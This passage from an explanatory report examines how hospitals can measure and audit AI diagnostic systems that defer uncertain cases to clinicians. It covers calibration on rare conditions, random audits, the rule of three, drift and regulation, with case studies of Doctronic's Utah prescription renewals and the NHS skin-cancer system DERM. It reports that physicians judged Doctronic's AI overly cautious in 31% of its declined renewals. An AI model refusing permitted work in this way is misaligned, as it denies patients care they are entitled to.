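If deferred cases take longer than average, a model with 70% coverage will cut clinicians' workload by less than the 70% its vendor may promise. Suppose 100 cases take a clinician an average of 10 minutes each, but the 30 deferred ones average 18 minutes. The clinician's work then falls from 1,000 minutes to 540, a saving of 46%. If the hospital had cut staff time by 70%, to 300 minutes, it would be 240 minutes short for every 100 cases, and patients would have to wait.

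The experiments give some reason to expect clinicians to work more slowly on deferred cases. Low confidence scores slowed diagnosis in the breast cancer study, and the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred on part of them. But these studies used written cases and past images, with no patients waiting, so they can't show how long real patients would wait or whether a clinician who sees only difficult cases all day would make more mistakes.

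*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes a deferral method that accounts for changes in an expert's performance, such as those caused by fatigue. When the expert seems less reliable, the model defers fewer cases. The method was tested only on simulated experts, and the paper warns that using it could reduce human oversight when the model is wrong. In a hospital, the model might decide the most cases on its own at the end of a long shift, when clinicians are too tired to notice its mistakes. The hospital could also respond to fatigue by bringing in another clinician.

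### A trial with the hospital's own clinicians

The hospital could start with cases from the silent run, for which it already has reference diagnoses. It would give clinicians the deferred cases and tell them that the model had deferred on a randomly chosen half, presenting the rest as ordinary cases. Any difference in accuracy between the halves would come from the message. The hospital could also mix in some cases that the model would have accepted, to measure clinicians' accuracy on those.

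Researchers should count missed conditions separately from false alarms, since misses can rise while overall accuracy hardly changes. With about 300 patients who needed treatment in each group, a trial would have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in missed treatments as large as the one Jabbour and colleagues found, from 31% to 42%. If clinicians normally missed only 5%, detecting the same 35% relative increase would take about 2,800 such patients in each group. These figures assume every decision is independent, so a trial in which each clinician handles many cases would need more.

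Clinicians' behavior may also change as they get used to the system. At the Kenyan clinics studied by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with AI Consult learned over time to avoid common mistakes before it raised an alert. But experience could also make clinicians more willing to accept the model's answers without checking them, so the hospital should repeat the trial after several months of use.

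## Finding the confident errors that deferral misses

Clinicians can only correct errors in the cases they receive. When the vendor's model is wrong with 95% confidence, it does not defer the case to a clinician, and the patient may go home with the wrong diagnosis. The hospital has to look for these errors itself, first in the data from the silent run and then for as long as it uses the model. Even a hospital that keeps good records can easily undercount them.

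### Averages that hide rare diseases

A model's probabilities for a rare disease can be badly miscalibrated even when its calibration error is tiny. Suppose the model accepts 10,000 patients and gives each a 0.5% probability of having had a stroke, but 2% of them have had one. The ECE for stroke is only 0.015, which would look excellent on the vendor's chart. But the hospital would expect 50 strokes among these patients when there were actually 200.

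Lechuga López and colleagues tested deferral for individual conditions. They trained models to predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays, then had the models defer their least certain predictions. The main model, MedFuse, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.021. Deferral should have raised its AUROC, which measures how well it separates patients with a condition from those without it, but the average fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

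MedFuse's AUROC rose with deferral for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of the training patients, but fell for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The table shows four examples, with the last column averaged over many thresholds.

| Condition | Share of training patients | ECE | AUROC without deferral | AUROC with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.045 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
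| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.021 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Heart attack | 9% | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8% | 0.009 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The two conditions for which deferral failed had the lowest ECEs in the table.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to severe miscalibration on the rarer conditions, but one of their measures exaggerates it. For each condition, they calculated calibration error only among the patients who had it, and got an average of 0.49. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly on this measure. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk and 20 of them have the disease, its probabilities are right. But its error among those 20 patients alone is 0.80, because all of them have the disease and it gave each a 20% risk.

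Part of the fall in AUROC is also unavoidable. The models deferred the predictions closest to 50% first, which for a rare disease removes most of the patients with a raised risk. The remaining patients all have a low predicted risk, so the model has little left to rank them by. This does no harm if they are healthy, but every stroke among them is a confident error, and the hospital needs to count those directly.

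Temperature scaling left MedFuse's average AUROC with deferral unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average from 0.71 to 0.76, although the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. That version had an ECE of 0.049, more than twice the original model's, so ECE was again a poor guide to performance with deferral.

### Counting errors by disease, group and harm

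Checking calibration for each diagnosis the model gives is useful but can miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose the model diagnoses muscle strain in 1,000 patients with chest pain, with 98% confidence, and is right about 980 of them, so its calibration for that answer is perfect. If 8 of the 20 misdiagnosed patients have a clot in the lung, and the hospital saw only 20 patients with such clots over the same period, the model has confidently missed 40% of them. The hospital also has to start from the patients who turned out to have each dangerous disease and check the model's answers for them.

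Error rates also need to be measured separately for each patient group. If the model is wrong about 2% of 900 accepted patients who speak the hospital's main language and 12% of 100 who need an interpreter, its overall error rate is 3%. That average doesn't show that the error rate is six times higher for patients who need an interpreter.

Sometimes there is too little evidence to tell how well a model works for a group of patients. The British system DERM checks skin lesions for cancer in people whose doctors have referred them for urgent assessment. NICE advises England's National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use. According to its *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, patients with black or brown skin get an additional review by a healthcare professional, because skin cancer is less common in these groups and DERM's performance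 is less certain. A hospital could similarly defer all patients in any group with too few audited cases until it has audited more.

The hospital should also weight errors by harm, as it did when setting the threshold. Suppose two models each make 20 errors per 1,000 accepted patients, and the weights are the same as before (10 reviews for a minor error and 1,000 for a missed clot). A model with 20 minor errors has a loss of 200 reviews, while one with 19 minor errors and one missed clot has a loss of 1,190. Because the weights are a matter of judgment, the hospital should publish the number of errors at each level of harm alongside the weighted total.

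### Errors that nobody follows up

An accepted case may not get the second look that every deferred case gets, and the hospital then learns of a mistake only if the patient comes back or complains.

Suppose the model accepts 1,000 patients and is wrong about 40. Sixteen of them return because they haven't improved. The other 24 recover anyway, go to a different hospital or haven't become noticeably worse yet. The hospital therefore records 16 errors, a rate of 1.6%, when the true rate is 4%.

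Looking only at the patients who return does not solve the problem, because patients with a wrong diagnosis are more likely to return. If 150 of the 1,000 come back and 16 of them were misdiagnosed, the error rate among them is about 11%, far higher than the rate among all 1,000.

Missing follow-up also inflates sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a system flags. If a system flags 80 of 100 cancers and clears the other 20, its sensitivity is 80%. If only 5 of those 20 are later found, its measured sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%.

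The remedy is to pick accepted cases at random and find out what was wrong with each patient, whether or not the patient came back. In a random sample of 300 of the 1,000 patients, the hospital would expect to find about 12 errors. Finding 12 would give an estimated error rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%.

### Who checks the accepted cases

The reviewers' verdict serves as a reference diagnosis, so it should not depend on the model's answer or on the notes the model read. A phone call to the patient after a month is often enough to find out whether another hospital changed the diagnosis. The hospital may have to offer some patients a scan that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

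One option is to use a language model as the reviewer, since it can check every case. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with ten physicians in marking written answers to exam-style questions. The best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71). But five of the nine models had also written the answers, and four of those five marked their own answers more favorably than models from other families did. Seven of the nine almost never declined to give a verdict, while the physicians declined more often as questions got harder.

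A model from a different developer could therefore help pick out suspicious cases for an extra check, but it should not supply the reference diagnosis. If it makes the same mistakes as the vendor's model, the audit will miss the confident errors it is meant to find.

Physicians make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, even a few wrong verdicts can distort the measured error rate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 accepted cases, and the model's answer is wrong in 10 of them. They find 9 of the 10 but also mark 2% of the 990 right answers as errors. They would then report about 29 errors, nearly three times the true number.

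A second reviewer can recheck the 29 flagged cases and remove most of those flagged by mistake. But a second reviewer who sees only those cases can't find the error that the first reviewer missed, so they should also review a random sample of the cases that the first reviewer passed.

The hospital can sample dangerous complaints more heavily if it then weights each group by its share of accepted cases. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 accepted cases are routine and 1,000 involve chest pain. The hospital audits 300 of each and finds 3 errors in the first group and 12 in the second. The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. Pooling the groups without weights would give 15 errors in 600 cases, or 2.5%.

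### The rule of three

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

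$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is called the rule of three. With no errors in 300 audited cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without an error. The table extends the calculation to audits that find a few errors.

| Errors found | Highest plausible rate, 300 cases | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.10% |
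| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.26% |

The limits apply to whatever group the hospital sampled from. If 300 audited cases include 15 patients over 90, and the model was right about all of them, its error rate in patients over 90 could still be about 18%. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 20%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

For a disease that kills quickly, even 1 error in 1,000 may be too many. A hospital could take years to audit 3,000 accepted cases of one complaint, but it can pool its audits with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the model and have similar patients. If that isn't possible, letting clinicians handle that complaint may be more sensible.

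### Drift, updates and stopping rules

An audit measures how the model performed on patients from the past few months. The mix of infections changes with the season, doctors adopt new tests, and hospitals replace their record systems. Any of these changes can make the model less accurate without making it less confident, a problem known as drift.

The hospital can spot some warning signs without reference diagnoses by tracking the share of cases the model accepts, its average confidence, the diagnoses it gives and the number of accepted patients who return. If the share of accepted cases rises from 70% to 80% in a month and the patients seem no different, the hospital should find out why. But accuracy can fall while these figures stay level, so the random audits have to continue for as long as the model is in use.

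The hospital also needs to decide in advance which audit results would make it pause the model. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1%, audits 300 accepted cases each quarter and pauses the model if it finds seven or more errors. If the true rate is 1%, it will pause the model needlessly in about 3% of quarters. With this rule, the hospital will detect a rise to 3% in about 80% of quarters but a rise to 2% in only about 40%, so it should also look at the total number of errors over several quarters.

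This kind of rule is slow. If the model accepts 9,000 patients a quarter, an error rate of 3% means about 270 wrong diagnoses before the audit is complete. The hospital therefore needs a faster rule for serious harm. For example, after a single confident miss of a life-threatening disease, it could send all patients with the same complaint to clinicians until someone has investigated. The hospital can agree on such rules more easily before the launch, when it does not yet depend on the time the model saves.

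An update to the model can make earlier audits irrelevant. Before switching versions, the hospital can run the new one on the cases it has already audited. The most important cases to examine are those the old version deferred and the new one accepts, because these are the new risks. If the new version is right about all 120 such cases, the error rate among them could still be as high as 2.5% by the rule of three. The vendor should not see the audited cases, since it could tune the model to do well on them.

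Changes to a prompt or a threshold need the same check, so the hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce them beforehand.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI in the European Union may fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the high-risk provisions of the AI Act. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The device regulation requires a clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical evidence, but it doesn't set a maximum ECE or a maximum error rate among accepted cases, so a certified product may never have undergone the tests described above.

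In the United Kingdom, the requirements depend partly on how much the system does by itself. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* says that the NHS can use AI for skin cancer autonomously only if it is certified in two device classes, UKCA IIa and CE III. It adds that a lack of independently assessed real-world data has held back autonomous use.

NICE required more than certification for DERM. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use the system only while the evidence set out in an agreed plan is being collected. NICE also asks services to reduce the risk of missed or delayed cancer diagnoses during that time. This is closer to what a hospital needs, because permission to use the system depends on continued follow-up.

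The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes to an AI device and how they will test them. Hospitals could use this as a model for their contracts with vendors. But the FDA does not examine every system that makes clinical decisions. Doctronic's program in Utah went ahead after state officials waived the rules that would have prevented it, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

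Two reporting guidelines, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, list what researchers should disclose in published studies. DECIDE-AI covers early trials of AI in live care, and its items include errors and any changes made to the system during the study. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care, and its items include details such as the model's version. Neither sets a standard that the model has to meet, so a paper could follow either checklist perfectly while describing a model that makes many confident errors.

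### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic publishes more about the cases its renewal program accepts than is published for most products. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterward. The system then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later stages differently, with checks on 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third.

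Even if physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate for that group of medicines could still be 1.2%. If they then checked 10% of the next 1,000 renewals and found no errors in those 100, they could only rule out rates above about 3%.

The early results were fairly good but imperfect. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

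The 97% figure may be too high because it comes from a one-sided correction. A second physician could overrule an objection, but Fierce Healthcare does not describe any second review of the approvals. Suppose each physician would mistakenly approve 30% of inappropriate renewals. Out of 100 such renewals, the first would approve 30, and the second would approve 21 of the other 70. The program would then count 51 of the 100 as appropriate. The 91% figure, however, may be too low, because a request for more information doesn't always mean the renewal was wrong.

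Both physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that the system can see patients' lab results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. If the AI never receives an abnormal result, nothing would prompt it to defer the case or prompt a reviewer with the same information to object.

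Nonalgorithmic reports data for a longer period, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Between January and September, people made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. This is hard to reconcile with the 72%, unless that figure excludes the many requests that never reached a decision. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. That would be about 2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, but the number reviewed isn't given.

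Doctronic has also said there were no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report only harm that it "becomes aware" of. A patient who gets worse on a drug that a doctor would have stopped may not suspect the drug or tell Doctronic. Even with perfect follow-up, zero adverse events in 600 renewals would be compatible with a rate of 0.5%.

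The agreement requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The two groups are reported separately, so wrong approvals aren't lost among cautious refusals. But the reporting clause doesn't mention the model's confidence, so the figures wouldn't show whether the AI was confident in its wrong approvals. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the termination clause doesn't name an error rate at which the state would do so.

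The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the program, reports that Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians by risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the state has started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. The slides also report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the rate of agreement doesn't show whether the AI's mistakes are as harmless as the ones doctors disagree about.

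Tuning could soon make these results out of date. When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more. The adjusted system would accept cases that the old one had passed to a doctor, and the approval rates measured so far would provide little evidence about those cases.

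### Skin cancer checks in the NHS

DERM's accepted cases are the lesions it classifies as benign. Patients with these lesions leave the urgent cancer pathway and receive written advice from a healthcare professional, while an NHS dermatologist reviews the lesions DERM classifies as cancerous or precancerous. The most serious confident error is therefore a cancer that DERM classifies as benign.

NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the company's results from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. DERM caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas, the most dangerous common type. The data came from 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 (32%) had been assessed in secondary care with a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes. The rest are much less useful for judging how the current version performs. The 97% would also be too high if cancers in the lesions DERM cleared were less likely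 to be diagnosed than cancers in the lesions it flagged.

DERM's developer, Skin Analytics, says it has assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients since 2020. It publishes a summary of DERM's performance from December 2023 to the end of 2025, based on lesion outcomes from its regular safety monitoring. Few vendors of diagnostic AI can show several years of results from live use, and a hospital should give these results more weight than any exam score. But the company compiles the figures itself, and an independent audit of cleared lesions would be stronger evidence.

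*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* focuses on negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are free of the disease. This measure suits this purpose better than sensitivity because it directly describes the accepted cases. When the disease is rare, though, it can be high even for a poor system. If 200 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas and a system clears 4,000 lesions, including 10 melanomas, its negative predictive value is 99.75%. Clearing 4,000 lesions at random would miss about 80 melanomas and still give a value of 98%.

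A hospital considering such a system should therefore ask for the counts behind the percentage: how many lesions the current version cleared, how many of those have a confirmed outcome, and how many turned out to be cancer.
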